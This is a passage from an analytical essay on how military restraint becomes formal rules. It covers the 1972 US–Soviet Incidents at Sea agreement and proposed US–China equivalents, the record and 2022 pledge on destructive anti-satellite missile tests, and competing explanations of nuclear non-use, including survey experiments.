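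The stronger evidence is that the improvement lasted. The earlier lull ended after little more than a year, but in 1985 John Lehman, then Secretary of the Navy, said that incidents were still far below the level of the 1960s and early 1970s, according to an account by FAS. In 1983 he had also told reporters that a pattern of Soviet harassment stopped when the Americans raised it at a review. The Americans had also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. Lehman was defending his own department's policy, but his administration had little interest in praising Soviet conduct.

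The 1972 agreement applied only on the high seas, so it did not cover the Black Sea collisions of 1988, though they are often treated as a lapse in its record. Two American warships sailed through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to assert a right of innocent passage, meaning passage that does not threaten the coastal state. Two Soviet warships rammed them on purpose, causing little damage. The admirals still discussed the collisions frankly at their annual meeting four months later and made recommendations to their governments. In 1989 the governments agreed on a common interpretation of innocent passage and signed an agreement on preventing dangerous military activities, which was modelled on the 1972 one and extended its approach to land and territorial waters.

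Griffiths stresses that both sides in the Black Sea had acted on high-level orders and had made their intentions clear to each other. The review could not have prevented the bumping, but it gave the two governments a forum for the legal dispute behind it.

More recent encounters have tested the 1972 rules. In April 2016 Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew close to the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic, once passing within an estimated 30 feet. Stars and Stripes (2016) reported that summer that both countries had agreed to uphold the pact. War on the Rocks' *Crowded Skies and Turbulent Seas* counts some 2,900 incidents between NATO and Russian forces from 2013 to 2020, with the three-year average rising by more than 60%. About 85% were interceptions of aircraft, which the rules allow if pilots fly safely, so the total cannot be compared with McVadon's figures.

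The two navies reviewed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). They had last met in July 2019 and skipped 2020 because of the pandemic. In March 2022, twelve days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, American naval headquarters was still preparing for further consultations. The U.S. Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022) told commanders that they were reporting too few incidents with Russian forces, which weakened the Navy's position at the annual meeting. Any count based on American reports is therefore probably too low. It is unclear whether the navies have held a review since the invasion.

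### What did the agreement codify?

Much of the agreement repeated rules that sailors already followed. Griffiths traces the collision rules back to 1846. Britain and France adopted a common version in 1863, and more than thirty countries had joined them by 1864. The two governments were therefore promising to obey long-established rules for steering and keeping clear, which their captains had been flouting.

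The new rules covered matters that the old ones barely addressed or left out. In its 2008 instruction, the US Navy notes that the collision rules do not fully cover surveillance, and that no internationally recognised rules governed encounters between military aircraft, or between aircraft and ships. The navies had little existing restraint in these areas to write down. They drafted the text because they had been aiming weapons, flying low over decks and crowding each other's ships, and because the lull of 1968–69 had not lasted. Redden and Saunders describe how American, NATO and Russian pilots later developed a practice of "due regard" for each other's safety, particularly after the agreement came into use.

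The case is therefore only a partial example of unspoken restraint becoming a formal rule. As with the test ban of 1963, an informal pause failed before the two sides reached a written agreement, but the two navies were still harassing each other when the Soviet Union agreed to talk.

Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, doubts that the agreement was an exercise in mutual trust. In a talk described in the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition*, he used American records of the negotiations to argue that each government cared more about reducing incidents in a way that suited its other strategic aims. In his view, the agreement changed the form of the confrontation without easing the tension. The American refusal to discuss submarines or fixed distances supports his claim about strategic aims.

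Winkler's history is much more favourable, but the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. According to a review of his book *Incidents at Sea* by Air University, the US Air Force's academic institution, Winkler argues that navies can cooperate because of political tension as well as despite it. The agreement did not limit either side's fleet, weapons or surveillance. Both navies intended to keep following each other around the world, so they had good reason to avoid accidental sinkings. Zhang's objection is a reason not to treat the agreement as a step towards friendship, but the agreement did not need to be one to succeed. Eleven other NATO members eventually signed similar agreements with the Soviet Union.

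### Would the same rules work with China?

American and Chinese officials have put many of the same rules into a series of weaker texts.

| Text | Form | What it provides | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet agreement, 1972 | Binding agreement between governments | Detailed rules, attaché channel, annual review | Submerged submarines, fixed distances |
| US–China consultation agreement, 1998 | Agreement between defence ministries | Regular meetings on safety at sea | Detailed rules and signals |
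| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, 2014 | Voluntary code among Pacific navies | Common signals and safety procedures | Any means of settling disputes |
| US–China memorandum, 2014, with an air annex in 2015 | Voluntary understanding between defence ministries | Rules for encounters between ships and between aircraft | Different views of the law of the sea |

The Americans kept the words "incidents at sea" out of the title of the 1998 agreement with China because the phrase recalled the Cold War. Washington wanted to use the meetings to work out procedures for ships and aircraft, while Beijing wanted to discuss broader political and military questions. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about 70 miles off Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. China held the American crew for eleven days, and military contacts stopped for more than a year.

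The Code for Unplanned Encounters began in 2000 as a set of signals drafted for a forum of Pacific navies. Representatives of 21 navies, including China's, endorsed it at Qingdao in April 2014. It sets out how ships should communicate, but each state decides whether to comply.

In 2012, Pedrozo argued against giving China an agreement like the Soviet one, saying that its navy was not a global force and that the United States should not raise China's prestige by treating it as an equal. That argument is much weaker now that China has built aircraft carriers and has more warships than the United States. He also considered the international collision rules sufficient, but they do not apply to aircraft, and the deadliest incident he discusses happened in the air.

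His other objections are harder to answer. Much of the harassment of American ships came from Chinese fishing boats, cargo ships and civilian patrol vessels, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover. In March 2009, for example, two cargo ships working with Chinese government vessels tried to snag the sonar cable of the surveillance ship USNS Impeccable, then stopped in front of it. The two governments also disagree about the law. China claims the right to restrict foreign military activity in its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, while the United States and most other countries regard surveillance there as lawful.

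Redden and Saunders reach a similar conclusion by comparing China's motives with Soviet ones. They think the existing rules are good enough and that China sometimes breaks them on purpose, to make surveillance near its coast too risky for the Americans. They liken this to Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state deliberately raises the risk of an accident. By 1972 Moscow had its own spy ships off the American coast, and both sides wanted to keep spying safely. In 2012 China did much less spying abroad, and its officers thought an incident was unlikely to escalate. Redden and Saunders expected this might change over 10 to 15 years as China's navy and overseas interests grew.

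Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement* argues for a binding accord partly because negotiating one would force the two governments to confront their different readings of the law. Griffiths argues that the two governments need not settle the law first. The Soviet and American navies had also disagreed about innocent passage, and a working channel between admirals helped them manage the consequences. But both of those navies wanted access to other countries' waters, so they could agree on an interpretation, whereas China has mainly wanted to keep foreign forces out.

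Around the end of 2023, Winkler proposed that the American and Chinese leaders sign an accord on behalf of their governments. Beijing had repeatedly ordered its defence ministry to break off contacts, usually over Taiwan, and he hoped that a higher-level agreement would be harder to suspend. A US–China channel for AI incidents would face the same risk of suspension. Winkler acknowledged that accusations now spread on social media before officers can discuss them, so a Chinese admiral is unlikely to admit a pilot's mistake. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the nominee to lead American forces in the region, believed that Chinese crews had orders to be more aggressive. If he was right, an accord could keep the two navies talking during a crisis, but the harassment would continue until Beijing chose to end it.

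## Has restraint in destroying satellites become a rule?

In May 1972, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. Both contained a promise to leave the other side's spy satellites alone, though neither mentioned satellites by name. The two governments had already tolerated each other's satellites for nearly a decade. Governments have found it much harder to agree on a written limit on testing weapons that destroy satellites. The superpowers stopped their tests in the 1980s, China ended the pause with a test in 2007, and the United States has tried since 2022 to make restraint an international norm.

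### How spy satellites became lawful

In 1957 international law did not settle how far up a country's airspace reached. On 4 October that year the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, which passed over dozens of countries without their permission, and no government formally protested. This suited the United States, which was planning to put cameras in orbit. In 1955 Eisenhower's advisers had recommended launching a small scientific satellite first, to establish that spacecraft may pass freely over other countries. Days after Sputnik, a senior Pentagon official told Eisenhower that the Soviets had unintentionally done the Americans a good turn.

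Photographing a country from orbit was a separate issue from passing over it. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and in August the United States recovered its first film from a spy satellite. The Soviet Union, a closed country with more to hide than the United States, asked the UN in 1962 to declare that gathering intelligence from orbit was incompatible with the peaceful use of space. It dropped the demand in the autumn of 1963. By then it had been flying its own camera satellites for more than a year, and its relations with the West had improved after the nuclear test ban. Either change could explain why it dropped the demand, but only having its own satellites gave it a lasting reason not to renew it.

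American secrecy also helped, because Soviet leaders could more easily ignore an activity that Washington did not publicize. In 1962 the United States stopped announcing the purpose of its military launches, and it did not officially admit to photographing other countries from orbit until 1978. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, does not mention spy satellites.

At first this was barely restraint, because the Soviet Union had no good way to reach a satellite. In 1968 it began testing a weapon that could. The United States had kept nuclear-armed missiles on a Pacific island for the same purpose since the mid-1960s. Neither side attacked the other's satellites.

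The missile talks gave both governments a reason to put this restraint in writing. They could not limit missile launchers without a way to count them. The Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors, but silos and submarine yards were visible from orbit. The two 1972 agreements therefore contained the same three promises. Each side would check compliance using its own national technical means, such as satellites, consistent with international law. It would not interfere with the other side's means, and it would not deliberately conceal what those means were used to monitor. By agreeing to rely on satellites, the Soviet Union accepted that using them was lawful.

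The promise protected satellites only while they were being used to verify a particular treaty, and it did not stop either side from building or testing anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet Union paused its tests after 1971 and resumed them in 1976 without violating the 1972 agreements.

Later arms-control treaties repeated the clause, but most of them have now ended. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. A 1974 treaty on underground nuclear tests still has a similar clause, but it covers only the monitoring of those tests. The restraint has so far continued. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits*, published in August 2026, no state has fired a missile from Earth at another state's satellite. Governments do interfere with satellites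 in other ways, such as jamming. The *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* from the Secure World Foundation, which promotes the safe use of space, found that states were using only non-destructive methods against satellites in current wars.

### The record of tests

The Soviet weapon of 1968 went into orbit, steered close to its target and exploded, spraying it with fragments. In *Multilateral Space Security Initiatives* (2023), the Secure World Foundation counts more than a dozen such weapons sent into space between 1963 and 1982 as part of the testing programme. American and Soviet negotiators discussed a limit in 1978 and 1979 but did not agree on one. In August 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov declared a moratorium, promising not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space as long as other states did not do so. The Soviet Union had held its last test in June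 1982, so it gave up little by making this promise, which came as the United States was preparing to test a more advanced weapon.

On 13 September 1985 an American F-15 fighter fired that weapon, a small missile, and destroyed an ageing American research satellite. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* recounts that Congress then barred tests against objects in space for as long as Moscow held off, and that in 1986 President Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban. The Air Force cancelled the missile in 1988. Moscow could have argued that the American test had ended its moratorium, but it did not resume destroying satellites.

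After 1985, no state destroyed a satellite with a missile until January 2007. The lull was not quite complete, because the United States deliberately made two of its own rocket stages collide in orbit in September 1986 as a missile-defence experiment, and the US Army shone a ground-based laser at a US satellite in 1997. Four states have destroyed satellites with missiles since 1985.

| Date | State | Target and weapon | Approximate altitude | Trackable debris |
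|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1985 | United States | Research satellite; missile from a fighter | 530 km | About 285 pieces |
| January 2007 | China | Weather satellite; missile from the ground | 865 km | Over 3,500 |
| February 2008 | United States | Failed spy satellite; missile-defence interceptor from a ship | 250 km | About 175 |
| March 2019 | India | Target satellite; missile from the ground | 280 km | Hundreds |
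| November 2021 | Russia | Defunct satellite; missile from the ground | 480 km | Over 1,800 |

The altitude of a test matters more than the number of fragments it creates. At 250 kilometres the thin upper atmosphere drags most pieces down within weeks or months, while at 865 kilometres they can stay up for decades. Panda and Silverstein (2022), in *The U.S. Moratorium on Anti-Satellite Missile Tests Is a Welcome Shift*, noted that only one trackable piece from India's test was still in orbit three years later. The Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* reports that more than 2,500 pieces from China's test were still in orbit after 18 years. By the foundation's 2026 count, anti-satellite tests have created 6,904 catalogued pieces, of which 2,773 remain in orbit, probably most of them from the Chinese test. These totals omit fragments too small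 to track, which can still wreck a spacecraft.

### Why did the lull last, and why did it end?

Lamberth and Scharre treat American and Soviet restraint over anti-satellite weapons as a tacit understanding. The lull in testing lasted 21 years, but the record supports their view only for 1985 to 1991, when two rivals with working or nearly working weapons each refrained from tests while the other did. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia had little money for such weapons and the United States had no rival in space that seemed to justify them. Most of the lull was therefore due to a lack of motive or means.

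The law explains little of this restraint. No treaty forbade a state to blow up its own satellite, and the 1972 promise covered only the other side's satellites. The congressional ban bound the United States for a few years and, because it depended on Soviet conduct, put mutual forbearance into one country's law. But American restraint continued after the ban lapsed without a successor.

Concern about debris explains recent restraint better than it explains the lull. Fragments from the 1985 test took almost 20 years to come down, which taught American officials something about the harm such tests do, but there were far fewer satellites to hit then and the danger drew little public attention. China's 2007 test made debris a diplomatic issue. The governments that complained mostly objected to the fragments and to China's secrecy, and did not claim that China had broken a legal rule. Under the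 International Law Commission's criteria for customary law, that is evidence that restraint had not become binding during the lull.

The value of satellites explains why neither superpower attacked the other's. Both relied on them to count missiles and to warn of a nuclear attack, and the loss of a warning satellite could have looked like the start of an attack. It is less clear why their value would have stopped either country from testing weapons on its own satellites. In the 1980s many in Congress argued that the United States depended more on satellites than the Soviet Union did, and so would gain more if neither side perfected anti-satellite weapons. The Reagan administration replied that the Soviet Union already had such a weapon and that its satellites could locate American warships. Cost also mattered, because the American anti-satellite missile, launched from an F-15, had become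 much more expensive than planned.

China, by contrast, had few satellites to lose in 2007, and it faced an American military that depended heavily on satellites. It had made no promise and had taken no part in the superpowers' mutual restraint. France's first nuclear test, in 1960, had similarly strained the moratorium on nuclear testing. A limit that two states keep between themselves gives a third state no reason to observe it, and by 2007 one of the original two, the Soviet Union, no longer existed.

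In 2008 the United States destroyed a failed spy satellite. Washington said it did so to protect people on the ground from the toxic fuel on board, and it did not call the operation a test. Many foreign observers thought the United States was also responding to China. The limit also had no agreed wording, so nobody could say whether a shot fired for safety reasons was an exception.

### The pledge of 2022

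Russia's test on 15 November 2021 prompted the first serious attempt to put a limit in writing. Seven people on the International Space Station took shelter in their capsules, and an American official later said the test had spurred her government to act. On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would commit "not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing". *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (Kimball, 2022) reports that the State Department called this commitment verifiable by many parties. Several countries can track both a missile launch and a new cloud of debris, so verification doesn't require inspectors.

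Each word of the pledge leaves something out:

- "Destructive" permits a missile aimed at an empty point in space. Russia had tested its weapon in this way before 2021.
- "Direct-ascent" means that the missile flies straight from Earth to its target. Weapons already in orbit fall outside the pledge, as do lasers and jamming.
- "Testing" leaves a state free to develop and deploy such missiles, and to use them in war.

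The wording of the American pledge was deliberate. An official from an American ally told Sooi, whose *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (2023) studies how governments reached their positions, that Washington wanted to keep some flexibility to operate in space. Panda and Silverstein thought the pledge largely codified the policy the United States had followed in practice since 2008.

The narrowness also has a technical reason, because a missile-defence interceptor can be used as an anti-satellite weapon. An interceptor launched at speed *v* can travel at most about *v*²/*g* across the ground, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, or *v*²/(2*g*) straight up. So an interceptor with a range of 2,000 kilometres can reach an altitude of about 1,000 kilometres, high enough for many spy satellites. The formula ignores the Earth's curvature and air resistance but is a fair guide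 at these distances. Satellites are also easier targets than warheads because they follow predictable paths and carry no decoys. A ban on the capability would therefore restrict missile defences, which the United States refuses to limit, while a ban on destroying objects in orbit does not.

Restraint in destroying satellites is a limit of kind in Schelling's sense, since a test either shatters a satellite or does not. In the terms of the repeated game, a state also gains little by cheating. The Federation of American Scientists argues that a state can check its weapon through missile-defence tests and simulation, and that rivals already know what the interceptors can do. A Pentagon planner could reply, as the Lowy Institute acknowledges, that a weapon is hard to trust if nobody may ever test it in full.

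### Who joined, and who did not

Canada made the same pledge in May 2022, and the member states of the European Union followed in 2023. By October 2023, 37 countries had made it. The Secure World Foundation counted only 38 in November 2024, including the United States. That is about a fifth of the UN's members, short of the third that some scholars regard as a tipping point for new norms.

Support was much wider in the General Assembly, which adopted Resolution 77/41 on 7 December 2022 by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. The resolution calls on all states to make the commitment. Russia and China voted against it, along with Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria. India abstained. Sooi found that some governments that voted for the resolution had not made the pledge because they lacked the expertise to judge what it would commit them to.

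Of the four states that have destroyed satellites with missiles, only the United States supported the resolution and made the pledge. The other states that pledged have never destroyed a satellite, so their promises are weak evidence of a customary rule.

Russia and China say they object to the pledge's form and scope. They prefer a binding treaty, and since 2008 they have promoted a draft that would prohibit weapons in space and the use or threat of force against objects there. In a joint statement with several other governments, they called the pledge a step in the right direction but insufficient, because it does not cover the development, production or use of anti-satellite weapons. The United States has opposed their draft, arguing that it is impossible to verify and does not deal properly with ground-based weapons, which both Russia and China possess.

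They also accuse the United States of locking in its own advantage. Russian diplomats complained that some states would keep a sword while others went without a shield. The complaint has some force coming from Iran, which has never tested an anti-satellite weapon, but it is much weaker coming from Russia and China, which have both tested theirs and would give up no more than the Americans.

A Chinese representative gave Sooi a more revealing reason. States that already have the weapon have no technical need to test it again, the representative said, and international pressure and possible legal liability also discourage them. But a state under severe threat might want to destroy a satellite as a warning, and the American initiative would take that option away. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that such a warning would work, because the debris would endanger every country's satellites,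 including those of the state giving the warning. If Beijing values the option, though, a better-drafted pledge would not persuade it to join.

Relations between the powers also partly explain the refusal. The Chinese representative thought it was very hard for either country to support the other's initiative. A Russian representative said that before the full-scale war in Ukraine there had been signs of a compromise in which norms would come first and a binding text later.

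Russia has its own voluntary norm, a 2004 pledge not to be the first to place weapons in space. By October 2025, 37 countries had made it, about as many as had made the American one. The Secure World Foundation points out that the Soviet Union had already put weapons in orbit during its tests, and that Russia may have tested more between 2017 and 2021. The Lowy Institute's explanation fits both pledges: each side proposes rules that require it to give up little it values.

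### Does the pledge still hold?

The United States does not appear to have withdrawn its 2022 pledge, or to have publicly reaffirmed it under President Trump. In October 2025 the United States (2025) told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the UN should move beyond its narrow focus on binding measures against placing weapons in space. In July 2026 an American delegate told a UN working group that his government preferred voluntary rules, and listed seven proposals for responsible behaviour. The Lowy Institute noted that none mentioned the pledge.

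Congress never wrote the pledge into law, so any administration can drop it. In December 2022, two members introduced resolutions supporting the UN vote, but these expired within weeks. An American official quoted by Sooi said the Defense Department had been among the pledge's earliest supporters. But by May 2025, a Pentagon official was warning Congress against treaties or standards that would restrict American freedom of action.

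Competition has moved to weapons that the pledge does not cover. On 14 September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, said that the United States had weapons in orbit, which no American official had acknowledged before. According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026), he did not say whether they work by collision or by other means. The next day the head of the US Space Force said the weapons could defend American forces against attacks that rely on satellites. This suggests that the Pentagon might use them to disable another country's satellites during a war, which both superpowers avoided doing throughout the Cold War.

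China tested an orbital weapon in late October 2026, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say*. One of its four unnamed sources described the device as part of a system for striking satellites with a missile or other projectile, and two said the test left no dangerous debris. ABC News' *China tested space weapon in October* (2026), citing two sources, called it the first of its kind for China and probably not explosive. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was unaware of any test. President Trump responded that the United States tested weapons in space too.

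If those accounts are right, China tested an anti-satellite weapon without creating the debris that drew so much criticism in 2007. No state is known to have destroyed a satellite with a missile since November 2021, although three of the four that have done it never promised to stop. The states involved seem to share an interest in avoiding debris, but that limits them much less than an agreement not to attack satellites would. Russia may not share even that interest. American officials have accused it since 2024 of developing a nuclear weapon for use in orbit, where an explosion could disable whole networks of satellites. Putting one there would break the Outer Space Treaty, and in April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming that treaty.

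The American pledge covers only missiles launched from Earth, and that limit may soon matter more. Golden Dome, the missile-defence system that Trump announced in 2025, depends partly on interceptors stationed in space. The United States could destroy a target in orbit with one of these, creating debris, without breaking its pledge. The Federation of American Scientists therefore proposes extending the pledge to every test that creates debris, regardless of the weapon or where it is launched.

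## Is the non-use of nuclear weapons a moral taboo, a habit or a calculation?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Nuclear-armed states have since fought many wars, and lost some, without using one. The International Court of Justice found no comprehensive legal ban in 1996, so law alone cannot account for this restraint. Scholars have offered three other explanations.

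Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999) explains non-use as a moral taboo, which it defines as a shared belief that using the weapons is wrong, as distinct from the mere fact that nobody has used them. In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the political scientist T. V. Paul prefers the term "tradition". He argues that leaders hold back mainly because first use would damage their country's reputation and set a precedent for others. He finds "taboo" too strong because nuclear-armed states still plan to use the weapons and sometimes threaten to. Realists, who explain what states do by power and interest, think leaders hold back out of calculation, because they fear retaliation or doubt that the weapons would help them win.

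Suppose a president is fighting a country that cannot retaliate, and a nuclear strike would work better than any alternative. A president who shared the taboo would refuse to order it, even if nobody would ever learn who had done it. One worried about reputation would refuse only if the world would find out, and one who considered only military results would order the strike.

Fear of retaliation cannot explain every case of non-use. The United States was the only nuclear power until 1949 and far ahead of the Soviet Union for years afterwards. Britain did not use nuclear weapons against Argentina in the Falklands War of 1982, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them. States without the bomb have also attacked the forces of states that had it, as China did in Korea in 1950, which suggests they did not expect a nuclear reply. But a realist can respond that nuclear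 weapons would have been little use in these wars. To choose between the explanations, historians need to know what leaders said when they considered using the bomb.

### Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War

In her 2007 book, Tannenwald examines American decisions in four wars against enemies that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. She finds no taboo in 1945. Most American leaders regarded the atomic bomb as an extension of the bombing that had already destroyed cities in Germany and Japan.

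Five years later, when China entered the Korean War and drove back American troops, President Truman's advisers discussed the bomb repeatedly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave military reasons against using it. They had few bombs and wanted to keep them for Europe, saw few good targets in Korea, and worried that an indecisive strike might make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. Officials also worried about how other countries would react. In November 1950 a State Department official warned that an atomic attack would affect world opinion far more than a conventional attack with the same military results. When Truman let slip to reporters that the bomb was under consideration, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington.

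President Eisenhower, who took office in January 1953, wanted to be free to use the bomb. He told his advisers that the "tabu" around atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained that the Soviet Union had persuaded people to put these weapons in a special category. That March, Dulles conceded that world opinion ruled out using them for the time being. These remarks are strong evidence of an inhibition, because both men were speaking in private and wanted to be rid of it. A shortage of bombs no longer explained their caution, since the American stockpile had grown from 250 in 1949 to 1,187 in 1953.

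But the inhibition was not absolute. In May 1953 the National Security Council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the peace talks broke down. China agreed to acceptable terms a few weeks later. Tannenwald acknowledges that the bomb went unused partly because China settled, but argues that the emerging taboo prevented a casual decision to use it and so left time for a settlement.

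Vietnam is a harder case for realists, because the United States lost. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, later said he had privately advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first, although official policy in Europe depended on the threat to do so. In 1965 the weapons physicist Samuel Cohen described to State Department planners hypothetical devices that would use a nuclear explosion to propel metal projectiles, so that the target suffered only conventional damage. They all objected, even to a version in which the explosion would take place in the United States. Cohen concluded that they cared only about whether someone had set off a nuclear explosive in war. For these officials, non-use was a limit of kind in Schelling's sense.

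Richard Nixon had no such scruples about using nuclear weapons. In 1969 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, drew up Operation Duck Hook, a plan for a massive attack on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after huge protests that October. Tannenwald thinks he would probably have used small nuclear weapons if he could have kept them secret, which suggests that he held back only because the world would find out. Even this inference is uncertain, because the protesters opposed the whole war and did not know about the plan.

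Evidence from Vietnam also supports the realists. American leaders feared that a nuclear strike would bring China into the war. Tannenwald argues that there were plenty of suitable targets, including ports, bridges and railways, but four physicists who studied the question for the Pentagon in 1966 concluded that tactical nuclear weapons would gain the United States little against a dispersed enemy. Using them might also have encouraged the Soviet Union to supply some to the other side, and American bases were much easier targets.

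Before the Gulf War of 1991, President George H. W. Bush decided not to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq attacked with chemical ones. His officials hinted otherwise in public to frighten Iraq. Colin Powell, the most senior American military officer, told the defence secretary that they should not even think about nuclear weapons. John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that". Tannenwald's theory predicts such remarks, but the war was an easy test of it, as she largely admits, because the United States and its allies could win comfortably without the bomb.

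The records show that American officials found it harder to propose nuclear use in each successive war, but the reason is less clear. Those who wanted to use the bomb mostly gave way to other people's objections, which fits Paul's account as well as Tannenwald's. In a 2005 article, Tannenwald accepted that rationalists could also explain a convention against use by pointing to the weapons' unique destructiveness and the impossibility of defending against them. The evidence is also entirely American, and she notes that leaders of an open democracy may be unusually sensitive to public opinion.

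### What survey experiments found

If presidents avoid using nuclear weapons because they expect public outrage, the strength of the taboo among ordinary people matters. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested it in *Atomic Aversion* with a survey experiment, in which randomly assigned groups read different versions of a story. Several hundred Americans read about a plan to destroy a terrorist group's nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria with either a conventional or a nuclear strike. When both were equally likely to succeed, about a fifth preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, about half did.

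A strict taboo should not weaken so easily when the weapon works better. Most opponents of nuclear use also seemed to fear that it would set a precedent for other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. That reasoning is a calculation, but it is also close to forbearance.

*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) presented Americans with a choice like Truman's in 1945. According to Washington Monthly, the study gave mock news articles to three nationally representative groups of American adults. As The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons* describes the story, Iran breaks a nuclear agreement and then attacks an American aircraft carrier, killing 2,403 people, as many as died at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades, and the war drags on. The president can keep fighting, with 20,000 American soldiers expected to die,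 or try to force a surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city.

| Expected Iranian civilian deaths from the bomb | Americans approving of the strike |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 60% |
| 2 million | Almost 60% |

Raising the number of civilian deaths twentyfold made almost no difference to support for the bomb. Stanford News (2017) reported that Republicans, older people and supporters of the death penalty were more likely to approve of using it. Sagan told The Harvard Crimson (2017) that support fell in a version with a third choice, a diplomatic settlement that would work just as well. Many respondents therefore seem to have accepted the bomb as the lesser of two evils rather than welcomed it.

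Critics doubt how much these answers reveal. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran survey in 2020 with added questions about ethics and law, and argued that the original design understated how much Americans care about sparing civilians. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) objected that fictional stories lack real political stakes, so they ran an experiment before the 2016 presidential election using Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons, while voters were hearing both parties argue about them.

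The reputational explanation depends partly on how foreign publics would react. In 1950 an American policy paper, NSC 68, predicted that people in other countries would condemn American nuclear use more than Americans would. Schwartz (2024) tested a related idea in surveys in the United States and India, randomly varying which country carried out a hypothetical nuclear strike. He wrote in Lawfare that respondents supported a strike by an allied or partner country as much as one by their own. Between 37% and 54% supported nuclear use even by a foreign country. If that is right, nuclear use may do less reputational damage among friendly publics than leaders have assumed, though none of the hypothetical targets had nuclear weapons.

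More recent work makes public attitudes harder to explain with one theory. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports online experiments, begun in 2019, that varied the Iran scenario. In one version, continuing the war would kill only 100 Americans, while the bomb would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. The researchers found no general human approach to nuclear use, because answers depended on context, ways of thinking and personal differences. They warn against assuming that leaders would avoid nuclear weapons in a deep crisis.

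The surveys asked members of the public about hypothetical wars, and officials may be more cautious. Reid Pauly's 2018 study of American war games from the Cold War found that the officials and experts who took part were generally unwilling to use nuclear weapons. The surveys weaken the claim that most Americans regard nuclear use as unthinkable, but they don't show that a president would order it. They also point to a risk that leaders who hold back because they overestimate public revulsion will feel freer to use nuclear weapons if they discover their mistake.

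The reason for non-use also affects what would happen if the weapons changed. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article in *International Organization*, considers accurate, low-yield weapons that are supposed to kill fewer civilians. Leaders who hold back because of the destruction might come to accept such weapons, while those who object to nuclear weapons as a category, like the planners who turned Cohen away, would still refuse. The article criticises the survey research for not separating these motives well enough to predict what leaders would do.

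### How much of the norm is in writing?

Governments have written parts of the norm into several texts, none of which bans nuclear use outright for a state that has the weapons.

| Text | What it provides on nuclear use | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Tlatelolco, 1967 | The five recognised nuclear-weapon states promise in a protocol not to use the weapons against members | Everywhere outside Latin America and the Caribbean |
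| US–Soviet Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, 1973 | A shared aim of avoiding nuclear war, and urgent consultation if one threatens | Use in self-defence or in defence of allies |
| Assurances to non-nuclear states, 1995 | No use against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Exceptions in every pledge but China's; disputed legal force |
| World Court opinion, 1996 | Use would generally break the laws of war | Extreme cases of self-defence |
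| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | A ban on use, threats and possession | Every state that has the weapons |
| Three-power declaration, November 2026 | A statement that nuclear war must never be fought | Any specific limit, or a date for talks |

The treaties that create regional nuclear-weapon-free zones come closest to a rule against use that the nuclear powers accept as binding. States have created these zones in regions including the South Pacific, Africa and parts of Asia, but some nuclear powers have not ratified the treaties' protocols or have attached conditions to them.

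The strongest promise proposed for the 1973 agreement was dropped in negotiation. In 1972 Brezhnev proposed that the two superpowers promise not to use nuclear weapons against each other. Kissinger feared that this would leave America's European allies exposed to larger Soviet armies, which NATO relied partly on nuclear weapons to deter. After a year of drafting, Nixon and Brezhnev signed a text about avoiding dangerous situations, which preserved each country's right to defend itself and its allies. Four months later, the United States put its forces worldwide, including nuclear forces, on higher alert to discourage the Soviet Union from sending troops into a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours.

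In 1996 the International Court of Justice concluded that using nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to the law of armed conflict, but it could not decide whether their use would be lawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this part of the opinion, which passed only on the president's casting vote.

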